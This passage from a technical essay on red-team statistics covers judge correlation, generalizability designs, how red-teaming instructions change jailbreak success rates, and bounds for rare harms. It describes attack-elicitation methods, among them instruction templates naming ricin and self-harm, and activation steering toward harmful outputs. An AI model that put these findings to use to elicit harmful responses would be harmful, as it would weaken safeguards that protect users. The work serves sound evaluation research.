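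Judges also make the same mistakes on the same responses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset. The correlation was 0.60, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. They were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

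Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent ones on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At the same average correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between this panel and an independent one.

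Mixing different kinds of judge is more promising. On the safety data, Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight judges to six leading ones. The effective number rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67% to 71%.

With only two or three automated judges, a red team should treat them as fixed effects and report the harm rate as those judges measured it. A random effect makes more sense when a study uses ten or more judges to measure how much results depend on the choice of judge. Even then, the results would generalise to similar automated judges, not to people.

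### Testing judges against people

To find a shared bias, the evaluator needs human verdicts on some of the same responses. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, put human and automated verdicts into one regression. For yes/no verdicts on harm, its main terms are:

| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Grader | Is the judge stricter or more lenient than people overall? |
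| Model | Which AI model is more harmful, after allowing for who graded it? |
| Grader × model | Is the judge harder on one AI model than people are? |
| Grader × item | Does the judge depart from people on particular prompts? |

For a red team comparing models, the grader × model term matters most, because a judge that favours one model can distort the comparison. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the framework, notes that judges tend to give higher grades to responses from their own model family.

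When there are several human and automated graders, Dubois and colleagues draw each grader's effect from a distribution for its type. The difference between the two distributions' means estimates how automated graders as a class differ from human graders. Their example has three graders of each type, so the estimated spread within each type depends heavily on the prior.

The framework can also distinguish bias from noise. Dubois and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. In one example, alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially when they removed each grader's general severity from the fitted model and recalculated alpha on newly simulated scores. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in severity, which an evaluator can correct. Random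 inconsistency would have required more ratings. All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real judges are.

Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a judge and a person as practically equivalent if the grader coefficient clearly lies between about −0.18 and 0.18 on the logit scale. At a harm rate of 10%, a shift of 0.18 raises the rate to 11.7%. A red team that cares about smaller differences needs a narrower range.

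The regression uses human scores as a form of ground truth. If the human raters disagree as much as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, the estimated bias of an automated judge depends on which raters the evaluator recruited.

### What majority votes discard

Many evaluators reduce the ratings of each response to a majority vote. This can change the harm rate as well as hide disagreement. The 1,000 ratings in the illustrative test include 100 "harmful" verdicts, which could fall on the 200 responses in several ways:

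| Distribution of the 100 "harmful" verdicts | Average of all ratings | Harm rate by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 responses with five each | 10% | 10% |
| 50 responses with two each | 10% | 0% |
| 33 responses with three each and one with one | 10% | 16.5% |

The majority rate instead measures the share of responses that most of the panel considers harmful, which may be the right measure for some purposes. But someone with only the majority verdicts cannot recover the average, estimate any rater's severity, or tell that two of the five raters objected to a quarter of the responses.

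Publishing the number of "harmful" votes for each response is better but still leaves out who cast them. Suppose each of the 200 responses received exactly one "harmful" vote from the five raters. One rater may have misunderstood the instructions and marked everything harmful, or each rater may have marked a different 40 responses harmful. The vote counts are identical in both cases, and the majority harm rate is 0%. Publishing an identifier for each rater would distinguish the two cases.

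Pandita and colleagues report that evaluators typically lack persistent rater identifiers, and that many datasets combine the ratings before publication. Without identifiers, an analyst cannot fit a many-facet model, resample whole raters, or cluster by rater. Random codes are enough to link one person's ratings without publishing a name. Group predictors also require demographic information, which Homan and colleagues recommend recording. For an automated judge, the identifier should include the model version and the grading instructions, since changing either can change the judge's severity. Sachdeva and Boudol found that reversing the order of the questions made four of their nine AI raters significantly less likely to flag hate speech.

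## Where the variation lies and what it implies for test design

A red team that knows how much its results vary across scenarios, prompts and raters can work out which of these to add. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, does this in two steps. A generalizability study estimates the variance components from a pilot. A decision study, or design study, then uses them to predict how precise other test designs would be.

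To make the prediction, divide each component by the number of separate draws from that source in the new design, and add up the results:

SE² = σ²_scenario/S + σ²_prompt/(SP) + σ²_response/(SPK) + σ²_rater/R + σ²_rest/(SPKR)

Here S is the number of scenarios, P the prompts per scenario, K the responses per prompt and R the raters, all of whom score every response. In the illustrative test, S is 20, P is 10, K is 1 and R is 5, which gives the earlier standard error of 0.039. The sources contribute to that error in very different proportions from their shares of the variance in a single rating:

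| Source | Share of the variance of one rating | Share of the squared standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 9% | 27% |
| Prompt within scenario | 24% | 7% |
| Response | 33% | 10% |
| Rater | 4% | 54% |
| Remaining rating variation | 29% | 2% |

Raters have the smallest variance component but contribute the most error, because there are only five of them. The largest component, for responses, contributes much less because the test averages over 200 responses.

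The formula can then compare possible changes to the test:

| Design | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1,000 | 0.039 |
| Twice as many prompts in the same 20 scenarios | 2,000 | 0.037 |
| Two responses to each prompt | 2,000 | 0.037 |
| 40 scenarios with five prompts each | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| Ten raters | 2,000 | 0.033 |
| 40 scenarios with five prompts each, and ten raters | 2,000 | 0.030 |
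| 20 raters who each score 50 of the 200 responses | 1,000 | 0.030 |

Spreading the same 200 prompts over 40 scenarios requires no extra ratings and improves precision slightly more than writing another 200 prompts for the old scenarios. The design in the last row improves precision the most for the effort it takes. Each response still gets five ratings, but they come from a panel of 20 raters, so the rater term falls from 0.004/5 to 0.004/20. The red team has to recruit and train 15 more people, and it should assign responses at random so that the strictest raters do not all read the same scenarios.

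The best design also depends on the question. Suppose the team wants to compare two models, half of the scenario variance is specific to a model, and each rater is equally strict with both. The standard error of the difference is then 0.029. Using ten raters would leave it at 0.029, because their strictness cancels out of the comparison, whereas using 40 scenarios with five prompts each would reduce it to 0.026.

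### What the pilot has to contain

A variance component can be estimated mostly by subtraction. Suppose the five raters' overall harm rates have a variance of 0.00413. Each rate averages 200 ratings with a remaining variance of 0.026, so noise contributes 0.026/200, or 0.00013. Subtracting this leaves 0.004 for differences in strictness. *Reliability*, the chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this approach the method of moments. It needs no likelihood or prior, but it uses only simple summaries of the data.

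A pilot can separate two sources of variation only if it repeats one while holding the other fixed. Besides repeated responses to some prompts, it needs some raters to score the same response twice, preferably without noticing. Otherwise the red team cannot distinguish disagreement about a particular response from a rater's own inconsistency. Repeat scores are easy to collect from automated judges, but a technical fault can make them useless. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of AI judges, found that the service relaying the requests had returned a stored copy of the first answer in 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

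A pilot can be small if its only purpose is to find the largest source of error. Messing recommends at least 30 items, two wordings of the instructions and three repetitions, or about 180 calls to a language model, which cost less than a dollar in total. In simulations that met the method's assumptions, the design study identified the best single improvement 98% of the time.

The predicted standard error is less reliable than the choice of what to improve. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance in severity between the three AI raters was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With five raters, an estimate of 0.004 would have an interval from about 0.001 to 0.033. The standard error of the illustrative test could then range from 0.031 to 0.085, and at the lower end adding scenarios would help at least as much as adding raters. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings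 of the rating instructions, since they take little effort to write.

### Measuring how well a test separates models

Instead of a standard error, design studies often report the coefficient that Kishore used to compare fixed and random raters, known as the generalizability coefficient:

G = σ²_object/(σ²_object + σ²_error)

The object is what the test is meant to distinguish, such as AI models or pieces of writing. Evaluators often aim for a G of at least 0.8. If only the ranking matters, σ²_error excludes anything that shifts all the scores together, such as a judge's general severity. A related measure, the dependability coefficient, counts these shifts as error.

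Kishore's example shows that agreement between repeated ratings can overstate how well scores generalize. When each AI rater scored the same texts five times with the same instructions, agreement between runs was about 0.93. But G for a single rating was only 0.74 when scores were meant to generalize to other AI raters and wordings. Rating each text five times with the same AI rater and wording raised G to 0.78, while four ratings, from two AI raters using two wordings each, raised it to 0.88.

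### Judges and responses in AILuminate

Messing applied this method to a safety test. The study gave four AI models 36 public demonstration prompts from AILuminate, three for each of 12 kinds of hazard. Dropping three refusals left 141 responses. Three automated judges then rated each response as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts for about $12.

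The 44% of the variance that Messing attributes to judges is an interaction between judge and response. The judges mostly agreed about how often responses were unsafe but disagreed about which ones. The wording of the grading instructions accounted for about 4%, although a language model wrote the alternative wordings, and people might have varied them more.

The variance from an interaction of this kind shrinks with more judges or more responses, because the formula divides it by the number of judge-response pairs. Messing therefore projects that doubling the responses would cut the variance of the average by 38.7%, more than any other single change. In the illustrative test, doubling the prompts cuts it by only about 10%, since most of the error comes from raters' general strictness. Messing leaves general strictness out of the projection formula, treating the judges as a fixed choice whose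 effect should be reported separately. An evaluator who wants the result to hold for other judges should add a term for it, which would strengthen the case for a larger panel.

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, for nine times the cost, or about 30 cents at the prices in this study. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 3%, for 120 times the original cost. Human raters are far more expensive, so a red team that uses them would have to stop adding judgments much earlier.

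These percentages are less certain than one would expect from 50,760 verdicts, because judges disagreed about only eight or nine of the 141 responses (6%). The responses also came from just 36 prompts, and four models' responses to one prompt are not four independent samples of what people might ask. The interaction accounts for 44% of the variance on the probability scale but 87% on the logit scale. Messing uses the probability scale because the design formula requires variance components that add up when verdicts are averaged.

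The interaction's share also depends on the choice of judges. In a separate check, it was 23.8% with the original panel, which mixed stronger and weaker judges, 28.3% with three open-weight judges and 60.6% with three leading commercial ones. It is reasonable to conclude that a single judge is a poor basis for a safety score, but not that the 44% figure applies to safety testing in general.

Messing found a different pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for 0.5%. But once all 200 questions in the pool were in use, further money was best spent on trying more wordings. The arithmetic is the same as for the five raters. Averaging over 200 questions reduces the 43.4% to about 0.2%, while the 0.5% for wording is not reduced if there is only one wording.

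### When more prompts cannot help

Anand objects that Messing treats the item as the object of measurement, which answers a question about the quality of labels. A benchmark is supposed to tell AI systems apart, so Anand makes the system the object. The error then includes σ²_sj/n_j, where σ²_sj is the variance due to judges favouring particular systems and n_j is the number of judges. The number of prompts does not appear in this term. With one judge and unlimited prompts, G can therefore rise no higher than

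σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sj)

where σ²_s is the variance between systems. Messing acknowledges leaving out interactions between the judge and the system under test. For one system's harm rate this may do little damage, but it matters a great deal for a comparison.

Anand estimated this ceiling by having nine judges score 42 systems (14 AI models, each with three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5 on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the ceiling for one judge was 0.60. The nine included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a G of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 25 to five. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the evaluator says which judges it covers.

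Improving the instructions helped as much as using better judges. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to three. Asking judges to pick the better of two responses, instead of giving a score, raised the ceiling to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so an evaluator has to show each pair in both orders.

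These benchmarks test the general quality of responses, and judges may behave differently when they look for harm. A choice between two responses also cannot produce a harm rate, since both or neither may be harmful. Still, testing a clearer rubric in the pilot costs almost nothing, and a red team should do it before paying for a larger panel.

### Instructions as a source of variation

Red teams also give their attackers different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. Some define harm in detail, while others just ask people to make the AI behave badly.

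To measure the effect, the study used instructions from five real exercises, run by organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of risk (autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the domain, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added a request for instructions to make the poison ricin.

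The same language model then followed each set to write 100 attacks and refined them automatically. The attacks went to five target models, and a single automated judge scored the responses. Removing failed responses left 20,812 scored attacks, about 17% of which succeeded.

Feffer and colleagues fitted this mixed model, shown here with shorter names:

`success ~ detail + examples + definitions + length + (1|domain) + (1|template) + (1|target)`

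All four properties of the instructions were statistically significant predictors of attack success. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones, and a medium level of detail did worse than a low or high one.

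The random effects had variances of 0.074 for target model, 0.046 for risk domain and 0.021 for template, on the logit scale. A one-standard-deviation shift multiplies the odds of success by 1.31 for target model and by 1.24 for risk domain. Feffer and colleagues infer that the risk domain an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

The data cannot support that comparison, because each variance comes from three to five levels. The intervals below assume normally distributed effects and, generously, that the study measured the effect of every level without error:

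| Factor | Levels | Estimated variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 5 | 0.074 | 0.03 to 0.61 |
| Risk domain | 3 | 0.046 | 0.01 to 1.8 |
| Template | 5 | 0.021 | 0.01 to 0.83 |

Any of the three could be the largest. The five target models also came from only two families, Mistral and GLM. When Feffer and colleagues added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. The new value is well outside the interval in the table, which applies only if the first five were a random sample of the models people want to test. With the sixth model included, one standard deviation between targets multiplies the odds of success by 5.7, and the focus of the exercise looks much less important by comparison.

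#### The effective sample

The formula has no random effect for the individual attack or for the set of instructions. It therefore assumes that attacks written under the same instructions are no more alike than its other terms predict. Each set produced about 460 scored attacks. Suppose that success rates varied between sets with a standard deviation of five percentage points for reasons the formula leaves out. The correlation between two attacks from the same set would be 0.05²/(0.17 × 0.83), or about 0.018, and the effective number of attacks would be

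20,812/(1 + 461 × 0.018) ≈ 2,200

The standard errors for properties that vary only between sets would then be about three times too small. Low detail beat medium detail by 5.1 standard errors, and high detail beat medium by 2.9. With the corrected standard errors, these differences would shrink to about 1.7 and 0.9, and neither would be significant. The five points are an assumption, but Feffer and colleagues could estimate the real figure from their existing data by adding `(1|instruction_set)` to the formula, along with a term for each attack's starting prompt.

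Even that would not settle the question of detail, because each level has only one topic per domain. The topics at the high level are ricin, self-harm with a knife, and copying a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Success at that level was 22.7% for psychological harm but 12.5% for physical harm. Three other topics might give a different pattern, for the same reason that ten verbs cannot represent all verbs.

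The evidence on examples and definitions is even weaker, because both are properties of the template. Only the Anthropic and UK AISI templates contain examples, and only the Meta and UK AISI templates define harm. The study therefore has five observations for these two predictors, one per template, however many attacks it runs. Estimating an average and two effects from five observations leaves two degrees of freedom, so a t statistic must exceed 4.3, instead of the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. The square roots of the published test statistics, which are roughly comparable to t statistics, are 3.4 for examples and 2.0 for definitions.

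In a second experiment, a stronger model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks. The variance between templates rose to 0.207, and neither predictor was significant (p = 0.083 for examples and 0.182 for definitions). Feffer and colleagues attribute this to collinearity, meaning that the template term overlaps with the two predictors. When they removed the template term, both predictors became significant at p < 0.001. But these predictors have to be judged against the differences between templates, and without the template term, the model treats thousands of attacks as independent evidence about five documents.

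Attack success rates differed between these templates, in the same directions with both attackers. However, the second experiment reused the same five templates, so it provides little evidence about other templates. Feffer and colleagues accept that something else about the templates may explain the effects of examples and definitions. Length, the strongest predictor in the main analysis, is also partly a property of the template, as the original templates ran from 73 to 373 words. Length had no significant effect on the frontier model alone (p = 0.33).

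#### How large the components are

A logistic model is equivalent to a hidden score with random noise of variance π²/3, or 3.29, where an attack succeeds if the score is above zero. The three variance components are small compared with that noise. Target model accounts for 2.2% of the variance that the four instruction properties leave unexplained, risk domain for 1.3% and template for 0.6%. The full logistic model, including those properties, explains about 10% of the variation in individual outcomes. Much of the rest may be differences between attacks, which the formula does not separate from random noise.

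Small variance components can still matter for an average, as with the five raters. At a success rate of 17%, a difference of one standard deviation between templates changes the rate by about two percentage points. If a red team runs 1,000 independent attacks under one template, the ordinary standard error is 1.2 points, so the choice of template adds more uncertainty than the choice of attacks. Running 10,000 attacks would reduce the ordinary standard error to 0.4 points but would not reduce the two points of uncertainty from the template. Dividing the original 1,000 attacks between five templates would reduce the template uncertainty to 0.9 points.

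The two-point estimate is probably too low for a red team that picks its instructions freely, because it excludes differences modeled as effects of examples, definitions and length. Instructions take little effort to write, so a red team can have several people draft them independently, give each set an equal share of the attacks, and include instruction set as a random effect, as it would for any other scenario. A team that used only one set should publish it with the results, or at least describe its length, examples and definitions of harm, because the success rate applies to attacks written under those instructions.

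## Small samples and rare harms

Every method described so far needs some harmful responses to analyse, but a well-defended model may give only two or three in a test of 200 prompts, or none.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. If no response in the test is harmful, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though the test has not proved the model harmless.

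In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, drawing the true success rates at random between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals made by resampling the questions also missed the true rate too often.

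For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The 95% Wilson interval contains every candidate true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k harmful responses to n prompts, the posterior distribution for the rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

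For 200 independent prompts, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | No harmful responses | Two harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 2.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 3.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 3.6% |

The normal approximation is even worse for rare harms than in the simulations, because few of the simulated rates were close to 0 or 1. If the true harm rate is 1%, a test of 200 prompts finds no harm 13% of the time, and the normal interval contains the true rate in only 86% of tests. At a true rate of 0.1%, 82% of tests find no harm, and the normal interval contains the true rate in only 18%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate in 95% of tests when that rate is 1% and in 98% when it is 0.1%.

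None of these intervals accounts for related prompts. Bowyer and colleagues tested methods that included Miller's clustered standard errors on simulated questions grouped into tasks. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulated data came from the model that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which favoured that analysis, but its coverage stayed close to 95% when the true rates came from other distributions.

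### When no response is harmful

After a clean result, the useful figure is an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts all draw safe responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 200 prompts the limit is 1.5%. The limits of 1.8% and 1.9% in the table are higher because they come from two-sided intervals. A uniform prior gives almost the same limit. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives it as 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is also 1.5% here.

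Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that did not occur in a drug's trials. When a study finds no cases of a harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

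If a judge catches only half of the harmful responses, the upper limit on the harm rate after 200 prompts with none flagged doubles from 1.5% to 3%. The number of prompts matters most when a red team reports its results by scenario. A scenario with ten prompts and no harmful responses has an upper limit of 26%, so a row of zeros in a table of such scenarios is weak evidence of safety.

### What a clean result is worth

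An upper limit does not show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026) calculates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by comparing two hypotheses: the model has an elevated harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate of half that. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

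Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of an elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. A ratio near 1 means that the result is almost worthless as evidence. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench:

| | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result at the elevated rate | 0.5% | 59% |
| Chance of a clean result at the acceptable rate | 7.4% | 77% |
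| Likelihood ratio | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Probability of the elevated rate, if it was 50% before | 7% | 44% |

The same 520 safe responses are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% and hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

Kaur argues that people who dismiss safety benchmarks have overcorrected, and points out that at a rate of 1%, finding no harmful responses gives evidence 1.4 times as strong as finding one. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the acceptable rate over the elevated one. The elevated rate would produce 5.2 harmful responses on average and the acceptable rate 2.6, so finding only one would lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 13%.

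For rare harms, there is a rate below which no affordable benchmark helps. If the largest feasible test has N prompts and a clean result must at least halve the odds of an elevated rate, that rate has to be above about

ln 2/(0.5 × N)

With N = 100,000 this is about 1.4 in 100,000. A stricter standard raises the boundary. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and thinks both hypotheses equally likely before the test. The likelihood ratio must then be 0.01 or lower, which requires 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

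The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets, and automated tests can exceed it. Kaur also shows that better attacks can provide more evidence than additional prompts. Suppose attackers would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. A campaign that fails to break the model then divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. But each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, and the 90% figure must be estimated from tests on a model known to be unsafe.

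### Related prompts

The figures for 520 prompts also assume that the prompts are independent. Suppose that they come from 26 scenarios with 20 prompts each, and that the correlation ρ between the verdicts on two prompts from the same scenario is 0.3. The design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average, is then

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The effective sample is 520/6.7, or about 78 prompts, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.9% instead of 0.6%.

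This calculation is only a heuristic. Kaur describes the design effect as a variance approximation and prefers a model of how harm rates vary between clusters. Such a model gives different limits for the same clean result, depending on the shape of that variation:

| Assumption about the 26 scenarios | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| All 520 prompts are independent | 0.6% |
| ρ = 0.3, and scenarios' harm rates follow a beta distribution | 2.0% |
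| ρ = 0.3, and most scenarios never draw harm while the rest do about a third of the time | 3.5% |
| ρ = 0.3, using the design effect | 3.9% |
| Every scenario either always or never draws harm | 10.9% |

If a test produces no harmful responses, there is no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the result cannot show which row is right. The estimate has to come from a pilot or from earlier tests. Qiu found that, in the mathematics data, a pilot with 15 source questions typically predicted the effect of clustering to within a few percent. On a programming benchmark, the results of three earlier systems were nearly as good as those of ten.

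But ρ varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for mathematics problems built from the same template and typically 0.034 for programming tasks from the same software project. For 520 prompts in groups of 20, these values give upper limits of about 9% and 1%, respectively. Qiu also warns that ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so an estimate from an older model that fails often may be inaccurate for a new one that rarely fails.

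Qiu corrects the interval for ordinary results by multiplying its width by the square root of the design effect. This doesn't change the normal interval for a clean result, one with no observed harms, because that interval's width is already zero.

### Mixed models with few harms

A mixed model has the same difficulties, but they are harder to see. Suppose model A gives no harmful responses to 200 prompts and model B gives six. The log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity, so the best-fitting coefficient for A has no finite value. Software usually stops at a large negative number with an enormous standard error, and the difference between the models is then not significant by the default test. Yet if the two models were equally safe, the chance that one would give all six harmful responses is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

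Smoothing avoids infinite estimates. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) compares the ordinary rate with one that adds half a harmful and half a safe response to the data. If all 200 responses are safe, the smoothed rate is 0.5/201, or about 0.25%, which comes entirely from the added half of a harmful response.

Variance components can also be estimated as zero when harms are rare. Suppose four of 200 prompts elicit harmful responses, each in a different one of the 20 scenarios. Because the harms are as spread out as possible, maximum likelihood estimates the variance between scenarios as zero, and the fitted model treats all 200 prompts as independent despite its random effect for scenario. But this pattern would occur more than half the time even if the scenarios' harm rates varied widely, with a standard deviation as large as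 their average.

In *Logistic random effects regression models*, a comparison of statistical software, several packages estimated random-effect variances at or near zero in small data sets, and the Bayesian estimates depended heavily on the prior for the variance. Liu (2026), in *A tutorial on selecting, translating, and reporting variance priors*, warns that these priors can substantially affect the results when there are few groups or the data contain little information about the variance.

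When harms are rare, a red team should count harms as well as groups. Twenty scenarios with four harmful responses between them contain very little information about how scenarios differ. *Meta-analysis with a single study* suggests that more than about ten groups are enough to estimate the variance well, but that guideline is too optimistic for rare harms.

### The tail that nobody observed

Harrison and colleagues consider a normal distribution of group effects usually a good assumption. Their advice concerns averages, but the risk from rare harms may lie in a few extreme prompts. Compare two models:

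- Model A's prompts vary normally on the logit scale, with a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 1.5.
- Model B responds harmfully every time to one prompt in 1,000 and never to the others.

Models A and B both have an average harm rate of about 0.1%, and both would pass a test of 200 prompts about 82% of the time. But the strongest 0.1% of prompts each have a harm probability of at least 3% on model A and 100% on model B. An analyst who assumes a normal distribution rules out model B's pattern before seeing any data.

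A red team can study the tail by measuring small probabilities of harm for individual prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, with the randomness of its output turned off, 1.6% of the requests produced a response judged harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74% had produced at least one. Some of these may be false alarms by the automated judge, since an error rate of one in 10,000 responses would by itself flag 63% of the requests.

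Sampling 10,000 responses per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful response, that response counts as 1/1,000. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

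This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack, and it does not reduce the uncertainty about untested prompts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of extrapolating to more prompts. They estimated harm probabilities for 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. One method fitted a normal distribution to transformed probabilities from all the prompts. The other used only the ten highest probabilities and assumed that the tail followed a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

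The normal distribution underestimated the highest probability in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 250 with the normal distribution and 50 with the extreme-value method. Jones and colleagues also forecast how many prompts would exceed a chosen probability of harm, and those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 with the normal distribution.

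Jones and colleagues used a different transformation from the logit, so these results do not directly measure the error in a logistic mixed model. In most of their experiments, "harm" also meant one specific sentence or keyword, such as an ingredient of chlorine gas. The normal distribution did about as well as the alternative when they averaged a model's answers over several questions about misaligned actions. But the normal distribution failed badly enough elsewhere that a red team should not use it to predict the worst prompts without checking it.

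### Explicit priors and sensitivity checks

Bayesians reply that every analysis of a clean result needs assumptions from outside the data, and that a prior states them openly. For example, the ordinary rule of three assumes that prompts are uncorrelated, but people who report "less than 1.5%" rarely mention this. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) shows that even the Clopper–Pearson interval is essentially the Bayesian interval from a uniform prior with the prior information removed. An analyst can also repeat the analysis with different priors and report how much the answer changes.

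For 200 safe responses from independent prompts, it changes a great deal:

| Prior | 95% upper limit before the test | 95% upper limit after the test | Expected harmful responses per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 1.5% | 5,000 |
| Half a harmful and half a safe response | 99% | 1.0% | 2,500 |
| Equivalent to about 1,000 earlier safe responses | 0.30% | 0.25% | 830 |

The last analyst reports the most reassuring result, but nearly all of the reassurance comes from the prior. If the prior is published, readers can see this and ask whether the earlier evidence behind it concerned the same model and the same kinds of attack.

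Some priors have a larger effect. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes one from the statistician Harold Jeffreys that can assign a 25% probability to a system never failing and another 25% to it always failing. With those weights, the probability that the system will never fail is (n + 1)/(n + 3) after n successes in a row. After 200 safe responses in a row, a model would therefore have a 99% probability of never failing. Under a uniform prior, that probability is zero for any number of safe responses.

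Some evidence suggests that priors matter less than this in practice. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that a few responses per prompt were enough to keep its estimates from becoming more sensitive to the prior. But its benchmarks produced both passes and failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that conclusions can be "seriously sensitive" to the prior when there are no failures. Frameworks such as HiBayES therefore need the most checking in very small tests, where they are meant to be most useful.

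A sensitivity check shows only the effects of the priors it includes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, report results for a set of priors instead of one. They found that priors about average reliability mainly moved the estimate, while priors about how similar related tasks are mainly changed its uncertainty. For a clean red-team result, an analyst who varied only the prior for the average would miss the difference between 0.6% and 10.9% in the table of 26 scenarios, so the check should also vary the correlation and the shape of the tail.

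Engineers who certify safety-critical software use a stricter method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior least favourable to the claim among those compatible with these beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a model's harm rate is below 0.1%, has no other relevant beliefs, and then sees 520 safe responses to independent prompts.

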